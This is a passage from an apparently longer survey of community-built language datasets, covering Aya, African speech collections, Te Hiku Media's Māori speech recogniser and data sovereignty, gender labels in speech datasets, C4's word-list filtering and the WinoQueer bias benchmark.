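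Conflict affected the totals for some languages. Burmese had 35 active volunteers at first, but they stopped contributing when civil war spread in Myanmar. The Armenian organiser left because of a conflict in Armenia. Over two-thirds of contributors were between 18 and 35, and 68% were men.

The scoring system influenced what people wrote. Halfway through, the organisers introduced a quality score and encouraged contributors to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Answers became longer, and edited answers were 25% longer than before. Raters tended to prefer longer pairs, but the correlation was weak (0.27), so the extra length is not good evidence of better quality.

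### Did the human-written pairs improve the model?

In *Aya Model*, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned mT5, an older Google model with 13 billion parameters, on a mixture of human-written, templated and machine-translated data. They chose mT5 because it covered 101 languages, more than any other open model. Volunteers had contributed so much in Wolof that the organisers added it to the dataset, but the researchers had to leave it out of the model because mT5 did not cover it.

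Each version of the model trained on 25 million examples. Removing Wolof left only 199,500 human-written pairs, so the researchers upsampled them. Filling 25% of the training examples with these pairs meant repeating each one about 31 times. The table compares three mixtures. The machine-translated share includes translations of answers that another Cohere model had generated in English.

| | Mostly machine-translated | Mostly templated | Most human-written |
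|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written share | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| Templated share | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Machine-translated share | 70% | 30% | 45% |
| Accuracy on four new tasks | 73.9% | 75.1% | 73.9% |
| Translation into English (BLEU) | 29.1 | 25.0 | 25.1 |
| Translation from English (BLEU) | 19.0 | 18.6 | 18.9 |
| Summaries (word overlap) | 22.0 | 23.2 | 22.2 |
| Answering questions (word overlap) | 77.8 | 78.8 | 77.9 |

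The version with the most human-written data did not come first in any row of the results. It led on only one of the four tasks averaged in the first row, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Üstün and colleagues released the version with the most machine-translated data and the smallest share of human-written data.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of the human-written pairs, because all three shares change at once. Even the lowest setting, 10%, repeats each human-written pair about 12 times, so most of the gain from these pairs might already have been present there. The tests also match the data poorly, because most reward a short correct answer, while volunteers had written full replies to open questions.

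Professional annotators comparing whole answers preferred the released Aya model to mT0x, a version of mT5 fine-tuned only on the older templated data, about 77% of the time. Aya was trained on the entire new mixture, so this result doesn't isolate the volunteers' contribution. The comparison also covered only seven languages, including English, French and Russian, which all have plenty of data. Annotators still found repetition, factual errors and odd grammar in Aya's answers, which Üstün and colleagues suspect came largely from the machine-translated training data.

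On a translation test in 93 languages, the released model improved on mT0x by 47% in the languages with the fewest resources and by 36% in those with the most. Since 70% of its training examples were machine-translated, most of this gain probably required little new writing by speakers, though the machine translation required a model that already worked in those languages.

Adelani and colleagues therefore provide stronger evidence for human-written data than Aya does. They measured the same model before and after training it on the new translations, and compared those translations with a larger alternative. Equally clear evidence for Aya would require training one model on the volunteers' pairs and another on an equal number of machine-translated pairs, then asking speakers of languages such as Malagasy to judge the answers.

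Aya's volunteers also gave up control of their work. The dataset's licence lets any company use it commercially, including Cohere, which sells language models.

### Larger collections of African speech

Text data can help only speakers of written languages. According to Singh and colleagues, only half of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have a written form. Several recent African projects have collected speech instead.

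*WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the largest collections, produced by Google Research and partners. *The Thiomi Dataset* (2026), which describes a smaller collection for East African languages, puts WAXAL at 24 languages, with about 1,250 hours of transcribed speech and 235 hours of studio recordings for making synthetic voices. That averages 52 hours of transcribed speech per language. Diack, Nelson and colleagues did not train or test any models on WAXAL. *The Thiomi Dataset* also describes WAXAL as mainly West and Central African, although two of the languages it names, Luganda and Shona, come from Uganda and Zimbabwe.

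*Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) introduced South African Next Voices, a multilingual speech dataset. The team included researchers from the University of Pretoria and other institutions, along with staff from Way With Words, a company that had already worked on an isiXhosa collection. In Nigeria, the NaijaVoices dataset has 1,800 hours of Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba, according to *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), a paper on Kenyan speech.

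The amount of recorded speech in a language depends on who organised the collection as well as on how many people speak the language. *Voice of a Continent* (2025), a survey of African speech data, lists one collection with 1,354 hours of Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, but only 107 hours of Swahili, which has about 98 million speakers. Another collection has less than six hours of Wolof and less than three of Fon.

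Some of the available recordings in Kikuyu and Dholuo, two Kenyan languages, are Bible readings. The translation experiments suggest that a speech recogniser trained mainly on such recordings, even many hours of them, could transcribe everyday conversation poorly.

### Charging companies to pay for more recordings

Most collections depend on a grant and stop growing when the money runs out. In *The Esethu Framework*, Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) propose to fund further recording by charging some of the companies that use the data. The group includes members of Masakhane and of the South African company Lelapa AI. The proposal was partly motivated by a project in Namibia that had collected more than 5,000 sentences in the Oshindonga dialect with English translations. Its organisers never released the data because they could not find a licence that would benefit the people who had supplied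 the sentences.

The Esethu licence allows free use for research and free commercial use by African organisations. Companies from elsewhere must pay a fee, which has to fund more data in the same language through a local partner that pays speakers for their work. Rajab and colleagues argue that fully open licences mainly help those who already have money and computers, most of whom are outside Africa. The Esethu licence is less restrictive than the American dwarfism organisation's ban on for-profit use, since a foreign company can still obtain the recordings if it pays.

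The framework's first dataset contains isiXhosa speech. Eight native speakers read passages from *Vuk'uzenzele*, a South African government magazine, using phones or laptops. The organisers recruited them through existing networks of contractors and an open form, and recorded details such as age, education and birthplace. Eight people cannot represent a language with about eight million native speakers and 13 dialects, although Rajab and colleagues call the speakers diverse. Reading a magazine aloud also differs from ordinary talk.

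Whether the framework can sustain itself is uncertain. Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could expand a dataset from 10 hours to 893 in a year. They assume that monthly revenue starts at 1% of the cost of the original dataset and grows by 20% each quarter. Taken literally, those assumptions give a total for the year of

3 × (1% + 1.2% + 1.44% + 1.728%) = 16.1%

of the original cost. At the same price per hour, that would pay for 1.6 more hours. Adding 883 hours would cost about 88 times as much as the original dataset, so the projection must depend on something else, such as a rapidly growing number of customers or far cheaper recording.

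A foreign company may also decide that isiXhosa is not worth the fee and train on whatever it can scrape. The licence would still protect speakers from unpaid commercial use of their recordings, but it would not fund new recordings, and the company's products would keep working badly in isiXhosa.

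## Māori speech recognition: Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, keeps tighter control of its recordings than the Esethu licence would give it. It has trained a speech recogniser on thousands of hours of audio but does not release the recordings, even for research. People who want to use the recogniser have to accept Te Hiku Media's conditions.

About 71,000 people are highly proficient in te reo Māori, the Māori language, and 190,000 can hold a conversation in it, according to *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, 2024). New Zealand's governments long tried to replace the language with English, and Māori have worked to revive it since the 1970s. Te Hiku Media, which belongs to five tribes, has been part of that effort since 1990. It broadcast interviews with elders mainly so that listeners could hear how native speakers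 talked, and these recordings helped form the largest archive in the tribal radio network.

Te Hiku Media recounts its history in *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022). In 2017, after digitising thousands of hours of audio, staff began to transcribe interviews by hand and found the work very slow. A government fund then paid for Kōrero Māori ("speak Māori"), a project to automate transcription.

### Three hundred hours in ten days

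A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with exact text. The quickest way to get these is to record people reading sentences aloud, because the text already exists. Te Hiku first recorded elders because it wanted to transcribe voices like theirs. But Keoni Mahelona, who worked on the project, said in NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* that it also needed recordings of children, middle-aged people and second-language learners.

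The team launched its campaign on Facebook. The first few days brought 400 users but only one hour of recordings, and Mahelona told the Northern Advocate, a regional newspaper, that a good model would need about 200 hours. But in ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of speech. That averages about 80 phrases, or seven minutes, per person. Reading a phrase took about five seconds, which is much less to ask than ORBIT's 35 videos per contributor.

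Te Hiku attributes its success partly to the trust it had built as a tribal broadcaster. The collection grew to nearly 400 hours. In *Indigenous ASR*, Mahelona and Jones (2020) describe the resulting system as the first automatic speech recogniser for te reo Māori. They built it with DeepSpeech, free software from Mozilla.

### Who transcribed and checked the archive

People reading phrases aloud do not sound like elders in conversation, so the team also transcribed audio from its archive. One person transcribed each recording and a senior language expert reviewed the transcript. If a passage was hard to make out, the two discussed it and agreed on the wording. Te Hiku's language experts wrote guidelines on spelling, numbers and where to divide speech into segments.

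*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training data had grown to about 5,000 hours by 2024. The campaign had therefore supplied less than a tenth of the data. Two or three language specialists and three or four engineers reviewed each new version of the model together, and the specialists could stop a release.

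The specialists once declined to release a new model even though the overall error rate had improved. Many native speakers in the far north pronounce "wh" as "h", so that "whakarongo" (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo", but they spell it with "wh". Earlier versions of the model had handled this correctly, but the new one turned "whakamua" (forward) into "haka mua", which makes no sense. It also confused "ko" and "kua", two words that can begin a sentence. The specialists were willing to release a model that confused "ko" and "kua", because either word was grammatical, but not one that got "wh" wrong, because that misrepresented the speech of the tribes the model was for.

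The team suspected that 930 hours of added English had caused the model to write every "h" sound as "h". They fixed the problem by adding about 90 hours of Kōrero Māori recordings, which contain many regional accents, and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between Māori and English. The volunteers' recordings were thus still useful after the archive became the larger source, although the team added them together with the synthetic speech and did not measure the separate effects.

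### A 10% error rate and the test behind it

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the correct transcript.

If a ten-word sentence contains "whakamua" and the model writes "haka mua", that counts as one wrong word and one extra word, so the word error rate is 20%. The rate fell from 27% for Te Hiku's first model to 10% for its 2024 model. The team had changed both the software and the training data, so it is unclear from these figures how much the extra recordings helped.

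Te Hiku measured this on its own test set, Te Taumata, which has about ten and a half hours of speech from 37 people. The team considers the part with four native speakers born before 1930 the most important. Other parts cover younger speakers, New Zealand English, and meetings where people switch between languages. NVIDIA reports accuracy of 92% for Māori and 82% for bilingual speech, but the 10% error rate is more informative because Duncan and colleagues describe the test in detail.

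The test probably favours Te Hiku's model. The test recordings come largely from the same archive as the training data, the transcripts follow the same spelling rules, and Duncan and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards the far north's variety of Māori. They do not report whether any of the 37 speakers also appear in the training data. Te Hiku keeps the test set private to protect the community's control over it, which prevents other developers from training on the answers but also prevents outsiders from checking the score. An independent check may come from the University of Auckland's Archive of Māori and Pacific Sound, which began working with Te Hiku on automatic transcription (*Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test*, 2024).

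FLEURS is a public alternative, a speech test in about a hundred languages made by recording people as they read translated Wikipedia sentences. Duncan and colleagues assessed its Māori portion as they would a student's work and found it very poor. The translator had described heavy traffic with a word for physical or emotional weight. There appeared to be only four speakers, two of whom pronounced Māori badly. Some also misread their sentences, so a recogniser that transcribed exactly what they said would be marked down.

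As Te Hiku's model improved on native speakers, it got worse on FLEURS. Duncan and colleagues take this as further evidence that FLEURS does not suit their purpose. The model may also have become more specialised in conversation and less able to transcribe formal sentences read aloud, which would matter to someone dictating a report. It also got slightly worse on bilingual speech and on younger people who had grown up speaking Māori. The team accepted this because its main aim was to restore the native sound, although it expects younger speakers and learners to use the technology most.

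### Guardianship instead of ownership

Te Hiku regards itself as the *kaitiaki*, or guardian, of the recordings, not their owner. Guardianship (*kaitiakitanga*) includes duties to the people recorded, their ancestors and their descendants. Under Te Hiku's kaitiakitanga licence, any use of the data must respect the people it came from, and any benefit must go back to them and support the revival of the language. Kōrero Māori, the app for collecting recordings, places everything contributors record under this licence.

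Te Hiku rejects open data in its licence for the reason given in the Esethu framework, that people with more resources would gain most. It writes that by simply opening its data, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally". It objects to commercial platforms for a similar reason. Anyone who uploads recordings to Google's services gives Google the right to make derivative works from them, which may include training models that Google then sells.

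Outsiders can instead apply to use Te Hiku's tools through an online interface called the Papa Reo API. They send in audio and receive text, but never get Te Hiku's recordings or model. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, reports that every user must sign a legally binding agreement that bans surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building collections of Māori text or speech. Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, whoever submits data remains its guardian and decides whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service.

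The disability organisations' photo licences depend on users behaving well once they have a copy. Te Hiku avoids much of that problem by not giving out copies, and it can also withdraw access. But contributors have to trust Te Hiku as guardian. It calls its licence a "living license" that will evolve as Te Hiku sees fit, so the terms may change after someone has made a recording. Five northern tribes govern Te Hiku, but the volunteers came from all over New Zealand.

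The principle behind these rules is Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about them according to their own laws and customs. Te Mana Raraunga, a Māori network that promotes this right, defines Māori data as digital information "for, about or from" Māori and their environments, whoever collects it (*Data Sovereignty // Māori Data Sovereignty*). Under this definition, a recording of Māori speech remains Māori data after a company copies it from a website.

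Kukutai explains how this differs from ordinary privacy law, which protects individuals. A speaker can consent to the use of their own voice, but a language belongs to a group, and a company can use many people's data to draw conclusions about all of them. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recognises collective rights over cultural heritage. New Zealand law recognises the language as a *taonga*, or treasure, but the country has no law on Māori data sovereignty, and its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. Te Hiku can therefore enforce its agreements against people who sign them, but not against a company that finds Māori speech elsewhere.

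### Whisper's 1,381 hours

OpenAI found Māori speech elsewhere. In September 2022 it released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Chandran (2023) reported in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* that the training data included 1,381 hours of te reo Māori, only 0.2% of the total but more than three times as much as Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded.

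Members of Te Hiku's team responded with a post called *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). They acknowledged that a single model for many languages was ground-breaking. But in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), they asked where OpenAI got its Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to make something from the data and release the result. OpenAI said it released the model and code to help others build useful applications and do further research.

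A user of Hugging Face, which hosts copies of Whisper, proposed in *Māori language governance & removal* that developers consult Māori and retrain the models without the language. Someone pointed out in reply that the version in question handled only English. The request still makes sense for the multilingual versions, but retraining would not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

Te Hiku's researchers have tested Whisper and MMS, an earlier Meta model, on two shared tests, Te Taumata and FLEURS. Duncan and colleagues chart the results but mostly discuss Te Hiku's own progress. ElevenLabs, which sells speech software, lists Māori error rates on FLEURS of 36.5% for Whisper Large v3, 42.3% for Google's Gemini Flash 2 and 15.6% for its own Scribe v1. These figures deserve caution because ElevenLabs is comparing its own product with competitors' products, and newer models have since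 appeared. None of them can be compared with Te Hiku's 10%, which comes from a different test.

### Meta's recordings from local partners

Meta took a different approach with a speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no earlier system had covered. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta paid local organisations to recruit and pay native speakers. Meta aimed to collect ten hours of speech from ten people in each of 350 to 400 languages. Speakers answered questions, such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many acquaintances, instead of reading set phrases. They could choose from more than 1,500 questions and often wandered off the subject, which made the recordings more natural.

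Typists sometimes transcribed the recordings because speakers lacked a suitable device or were less comfortable with the written language. Reviewers inspected at least a few files in every language. Speakers recruited by a second supplier checked samples in 206 languages for Meta and found the wrong language code for 20 of the languages. Te Hiku's transcribers are less likely to make this kind of mistake because they work on one language and know many of the people in the archive.

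| | Te Hiku (2024) | Whisper (2022) | Omnilingual ASR (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sources of speech | Volunteers and the station's archive | The web | Existing collections, unlabelled audio and paid speakers |
| Training audio | About 5,000 hours | 680,000 hours | 4.3 million hours in pretraining |
| Largest model | 120 million parameters | 1.55 billion | 7 billion |
| Access to the model | By agreement, online | Free download | Free download |
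| Access to the recordings | Closed | Not part of the release | Paid speakers' recordings are public |

Omnilingual ASR may have gained little new Māori speech from this work, because Meta gave lower priority to languages that MMS already covered, including Māori. Keren and colleagues describe the MMS data as mainly religious, which raises the same concern as the Bible readings in some African speech collections. They also list FLEURS among their training sources, so the model may have learned from the Māori recordings that Te Hiku criticised. Te Hiku's published comparison predates Omnilingual ASR, and outsiders cannot test the new model on Te Taumata, so there is no public figure comparing it with Te Hiku's model on the speech Te Hiku cares about.

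### Control over the data and better general models

Keren and colleagues acknowledge that outside institutions can take language data and return little to the speakers, but argue that leaving a language unsupported is also a choice. Without speech recognition, oral archives are hard to search, and young people may turn to languages that work on their devices. Duncan and colleagues see a "saviour" complex in projects that try to cover every language, and object that developers pursue scores on general tests while neglecting what each community wants.

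Paying speakers and recruiting them locally addresses part of Te Hiku's criticism of Whisper, because the speakers Meta commissioned knew they were recording for a project. But once the recordings are public, neither the speakers nor their communities can decide who uses them. Someone could train a commercial product on the recordings and charge the community for it, as in the hypothetical case of Thuy.

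Te Hiku's restrictions also have drawbacks. A Māori speaker who uses a general assistant gets no benefit from the 5,000 hours, and the ban on building collections of Māori speech or text prevents companies from using the API's transcripts to train their own models. The restrictions cannot keep Māori out of general models, as Whisper shows, and may only leave those models with worse examples. But the community keeps data that outside companies want and cannot easily scrape, which strengthens its position if it ever chooses to negotiate. The financial return is less certain. Public grants paid for much of the work, and Te Hiku's papers report no income from licences.

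A community can use open models while keeping its own data private. Te Hiku built its recognisers with free software from Mozilla and NVIDIA. Omnilingual ASR's smallest model has 300 million parameters and can run on low-power devices, so a group could adapt it to private recordings on its own computers. For a language the system was not trained on, a few recordings with transcripts are enough to get some results, although Keren and colleagues accept that these are worse than those of a fully trained system. A community that works this way relies on data or models released by others while withholding its own data, and Te Hiku's response is that Māori have already had a great deal taken from them.

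Companies can also improve their products by working with Māori institutions. In RNZ's *Why Google Maps can't pronounce Māori place names* (2024), Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, criticised the low standard that global companies accepted for Māori pronunciation. Two years later, Google worked with Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori, the Māori Language Commission, to correct how Maps pronounces place names (Tukaki, *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy*, 2026). Pronouncing place names is a much smaller task than recognising conversation, which would require a company to negotiate for thousands of hours of speech or record its own.

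## LGBTQ+ people in speech and text datasets

Very few recordings in speech datasets are labelled "non-binary" or "transgender". Such a label can be risky for the speaker, because anyone who recognises the voice learns the speaker's gender identity, which the speaker may have kept from relatives or an employer. People who read Māori phrases aloud for Te Hiku took less of a risk, because they revealed little that their neighbours did not already know. Text about LGBTQ+ people is much easier to find on the web than labelled recordings are, but developers have removed some of it from datasets while trying to filter out pornography and abuse.

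### Gender labels in six speech datasets

In *Queer inclusion in speech datasets*, Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026) counted the speakers with labels such as "transgender" or "non-binary" in six English speech datasets. Researchers are likely to use these datasets to check whether speech technology works equally well for different people.

| Dataset | Creator | Speakers | Gender labels | Share counted as queer |
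|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice 22.0 | Mozilla | 94,911 | Four options | 0% |
| Casual Conversations v2 | Meta | About 5,567 | Five options | 1.44% |
| Fair-Speech | Meta | 593 | Male or female | 0% |
| Edinburgh accents (EdAcc) | University researchers | 122 | Speaker's own words | 0.82% |
| English Dialects | Google | 120 | Male or female | 0% |
| L2-ARCTIC | University researchers | 24 | Male or female | 0% |

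The 1.44% is about 80 people, and the 0.82% is one person. Three of the zeros were inevitable because those datasets have only male and female labels. According to Sheppard and colleagues, Fair-Speech had some non-binary participants, but its creators left them out because there were too few for reliable results. This is statistically reasonable, but it prevents anyone from pooling those recordings with others to get a large enough sample.

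The count covers only gender identity. It misses gay men and trans men who chose "male", so the percentages do not estimate how many LGBTQ+ people are in the datasets. All four researchers are affiliated with Meta, which created the dataset with the highest share.

### How many Common Voice speakers give no gender

The zero for Common Voice is the most striking result, because anyone with a microphone and an internet connection can contribute. Sheppard and colleagues write that all the datasets have a gender label for each speaker, but Mozilla's own figures contradict this. In a later release, described in Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026), 77,894 of the 99,724 English speakers, or 78.1%, have no stated gender. (Some people appear in more than one category, perhaps because they filled in their profile after they had started recording. Allowing for this, at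 least 76% never stated a gender.)

The same release has 11 speakers labelled transgender, 17 labelled non-binary and 42 who preferred not to say. The 28 transgender and non-binary speakers supplied 557 recordings, about 49 minutes out of 3,766 hours. They may have added their labels after the release that Sheppard and colleagues examined. Rounding is another possible explanation, because the datasheet for *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* gives only rounded percentages of recordings, so categories this small do not appear in it.

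Mozilla also erased an earlier gender label, "other". Common Voice originally offered "male", "female" and "other", and in its statistics for September 2022 about 2% of English recordings, or roughly 43,000, were labelled "other". In February 2024 Mozilla introduced more options, including "transgender", "non-binary" and "intersex". According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Expanding gender options on Common Voice*, Mozilla reset everyone who had chosen "other" to "no information", so as not to assume why they had chosen it. Contributors could return and pick a new label, but judging by the later figures, few did. A few prolific contributors could have made most of the 43,000 recordings, and "other" need not mean non-binary. Still, the new labels are nearly absent from the data partly because Mozilla changed the form.

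A shortage remains after these corrections. The 28 speakers are about 0.1% of the roughly 24,000 Common Voice speakers who gave a gender, compared with 1.44% in Casual Conversations v2. Meta paid its speakers and has not explained how it selected them, so it is unclear which part of its method led to the higher share.

The missing labels make it hard to find out whether speech recognisers work worse for these speakers. Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, tested two recognisers on an older release that still had the "other" label. They measured the gap relative to the error rate for men:

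gap = 100 × (error rate for "other" − error rate for men) / error rate for men.

If a recogniser gets 10% of men's words wrong and 13.7% of the other group's, the gap is 37.

| Recogniser | Catalan | German | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 4.7 | 37.2 | 0.0 | −2.0 | 5.2 |
| SeamlessM4T | 52.8 | 17.2 | 38.7 | 11.4 | −0.5 |

In this study, seven of the ten results were worse for "other" speakers, two were slightly better and one showed no difference, although Sheppard and colleagues cite it as showing that every model did significantly worse. The samples were tiny, from 8 to 86 recordings per language, and the largest gap, for Catalan, comes from the sample of only eight. Attanasio and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. Newer releases will not allow a much better test until more people choose one of the new labels.

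### Why an open call can grow without reaching people

Suppose 2% of potential contributors are transgender or non-binary, and each is one-twentieth as likely as other people to make a recording and label it. They will then make up about 0.1% of the labelled speakers. A larger call for contributors raises their number but not their share, as with the hundredth language in the invented corpus. It also attracts mainly those with the least to fear, who may differ from other transgender and non-binary people in age, country or way of speaking.

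A companion paper, *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026), points out that most men and women reveal little by stating their gender, but a non-binary person who answers truthfully comes out to everyone who uses the data. Speech is also harder to anonymise than text. Common Voice gives each contributor a code that links all their recordings, along with any age, gender and accent they have stated, so someone who recognises the voice in one recording can find the others. Mozilla forbids users to identify speakers, but this cannot stop a listener from recognising a voice. Mozilla gave safety as one reason for its original three gender options, since some contributors live where gender-diverse people face discrimination or violence.

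Distrust is another obstacle. In interviews cited by Sheppard and colleagues, trans and non-binary users of voice assistants expressed little confidence in developers' ethics or business motives. Contributors may also be put off if they can pick only one gender label, since a trans woman would then have to choose between "female" and "transgender", as though the two excluded each other.

### Two small collections with different terms

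Sheppard and colleagues compared the six datasets with two made by researchers from the queer community, who recruited participants by word of mouth and on social media after an ethics review. Participants described their gender in their own words.

The Mid-Atlantic Gender Expansive Speech corpus (MAGES) has 14 speakers who do not identify simply as men or women. Anyone who wants the recordings must meet the lead researcher and explain how they plan to use them. Approved users may train models on them, and one project has used the voices to make synthetic speech for people who want a voice that does not sound typically male or female.

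A Palette of Transmasculine Voices has 20 speakers who identify as masculine, including trans men, non-binary people and cisgender men. Sheppard and colleagues count nine of them as queer. Anyone can download the recordings, but the terms do not allow people to train or test AI models on them. The recordings are for clinical use. For example, a speech therapist might play them for a client who wants to hear several ways of sounding masculine.

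Both collections suit their purposes, but neither is large enough to show how well a recogniser works for trans and non-binary people in general. They also show that deciding who can get the recordings is separate from deciding how they may be used. MAGES restricts who can get the recordings but allows AI training, whereas the other collection is available to anyone but restricts use.

### The risks of labelled voices

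Someone could use labelled voice recordings to train a classifier that guesses whether a stranger is gay or transgender. Sheppard and colleagues call such systems "gaydar" technologies, and note earlier attempts to predict sexual orientation from photographs of faces. They cite no evidence that a system can do this reliably from speech, but an unreliable one could also do harm. Suppose 5% of people are gay and a classifier correctly identifies 80% of gay people and 80% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 people, it would flag 40 of the 50 who are gay and 190 of the 950 who are not. An employer or police force that trusted it would suspect 230 people, 83% of whom are not gay.

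Individual consent cannot fully deal with this risk. A volunteer may be comfortable being openly gay and publishing a recording, but a classifier trained on volunteers would mostly be used on people who never consented. Kukutai made a similar point about Māori data, that one person's permission does not address the interests of the group.

One compromise is to allow testing but not training, as Meta does for Casual Conversations v2 and Fair-Speech. A developer can then find out that a recogniser fails for non-binary speakers without training a product on their voices. But the developer needs other recordings to correct the failure, and the condition is as hard to enforce as the disability organisations' photo licences.

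A closed test would give more protection. The organisation holding the recordings would run a developer's model on them and report only the error rates, so the voices and labels would never leave its computers. Te Hiku already keeps its test recordings private. Developers would have to give the organisation access to their models and trust its results. An error rate based on a handful of speakers would also still be unreliable. Even so, this seems the best option for people who want speech technology to work for them but do not want to make their identity public.

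But closed data should not be the automatic choice. In StammerTalk, a project to collect Chinese speech from people who stutter, community members wanted the recordings to be public. Sheppard and colleagues think some LGBTQ+ people would also find public release empowering.

Their companion paper therefore proposes that contributors decide such matters before recording begins. They would first define the community and ask who might be left out, then agree on what kind of speech to collect, how to store it and who may use it. Individuals would choose whether to record, transcribe or organise, and how the project should acknowledge or pay them. Finally, the group would settle which decisions need general agreement and which each person can make alone, including whether to withdraw a recording. Withdrawal matters because voice coaching or hormone therapy can change how a person sounds, and a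 label may no longer fit. However, withdrawing a recording does not delete copies that people have already downloaded.

The proposal is a list of sensible questions and has not yet produced a dataset. The team acknowledges in the audit that it did not interview queer speakers for either paper, so its account of what they want comes from earlier research.

### How a word list removed pages from C4

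Text datasets can lose material that people have already chosen to publish. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a collection of English web pages used to train T5 and other language models. C4's creators started with Common Crawl's pages from April 2019. Among other steps, they deleted every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words, originally used to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions. The list included "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs, so a single use of "sex" was enough to remove a long article on sexual health.

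This step removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. These made up 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the sampled pages, were mainly sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics.

The researchers then tested 22 groups of identity terms with pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

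PMI = log [P(term and deletion) / (P(term) × P(deletion))].

If the list deleted 8% of all pages but 24% of those that mentioned a term, the ratio inside the brackets would be 3. Terms for sexual orientation had the highest values, well ahead of those for race and ethnicity. "Heterosexual" was among them, which suggests that the filter disproportionately removed discussion of sexuality in general. This affects gay and bisexual people most, because pages about straight people's marriages seldom mention that the couple is straight.

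Dodge and colleagues read a sample of the deleted pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual, including pages about same-sex marriage and dating. Most of the deleted pages mentioning these words were therefore the kind the filter was meant to catch, and keeping them all would have given models a lot of pornography about lesbians. But a filter that assesses whole pages instead of single words could keep an article on same-sex marriage and still reject the pornography. The word list also removed 42% of pages that software classed as African American English, compared with 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English.

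C4 is several years old, and it is difficult to know how developers filter text today. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports and found that some, including those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not describe any filters for harmful content. They also applied seven filters to recent web pages and counted the mentions of named people that each removed. The word list used for C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Two quality filters, which favour pages resembling Wikipedia or pages popular on Reddit, removed between 11% and 45% of mentions, and more of men than of women. The experiment did not cover sexual orientation, but it suggests that quality filters now deserve more attention than word lists.

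*SLAyiNG* (2025) introduces a dataset of queer slang checked by community members. A language model with one billion parameters predicted the slang examples better when its developers' quality filter rated them highly, while toxicity ratings made no significant difference. The filter may have removed the slang that the model handled badly from the training data. Alternatively, examples that resemble standard English may be easier to predict and also get higher quality ratings.

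### From 295 survey answers to 45,540 sentence pairs

The text that remains after filtering can also teach a model stereotypes. Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) built *WinoQueer*, a test for such stereotypes based on the experiences of LGBTQ+ people. They recruited 295 English-speaking adults through university mailing lists, community groups and social media, and asked which stereotypes had harmed them.

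The researchers read the answers and extracted 182 phrases. They combined these with 11 sentence templates, 60 names, three sets of pronouns and nine identity groups, then paired each sentence with a version about straight or cisgender people. One pair is "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful". The benchmark has 45,540 pairs.

To score a pair, the researchers add up the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to the words the two sentences share. They leave out the identity terms because otherwise one sentence might score higher merely because "LGBTQ" is a more common word than "heterosexual". A model's bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotype scores higher for LGBTQ+ people, so 50 is neutral. The bias score counts the direction of each difference but not its size, so a model that gives "sinful" a probability 1% higher after "LGBTQ people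 are" gets the same result for that pair as one that gives it a probability a hundred times higher.

Felkner and colleagues tested 20 models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. All scored above 50, and the average was 66.5. Larger models were not consistently better or worse. Bias was highest against asexual people, with an average score of 75.9.

The respondents supplied knowledge that a general group of annotators might have lacked. Most respondents were American, however, and the sample under-represented older people and Black, Hispanic and Native American people. The researchers decided which phrases to use and how to combine them.

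### Tweets compared with news

Felkner and colleagues then fine-tuned 16 of the models on two collections of text: 118,894 articles about LGBTQ+ issues from American news media, and 4.3 million tweets on similar subjects. Each collection had about 4.1 million sentences. They had predicted in *Towards WinoQueer* (2022) that text by queer people about themselves would reduce bias more than news reports about them. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published scores.

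| | Before fine-tuning | After news | After tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bias score | 66.5 | 57.2 | 49.5 |
| Average distance from 50 | 16.5 | 9.2 | 7.5 |
| Models below 50 | 0 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

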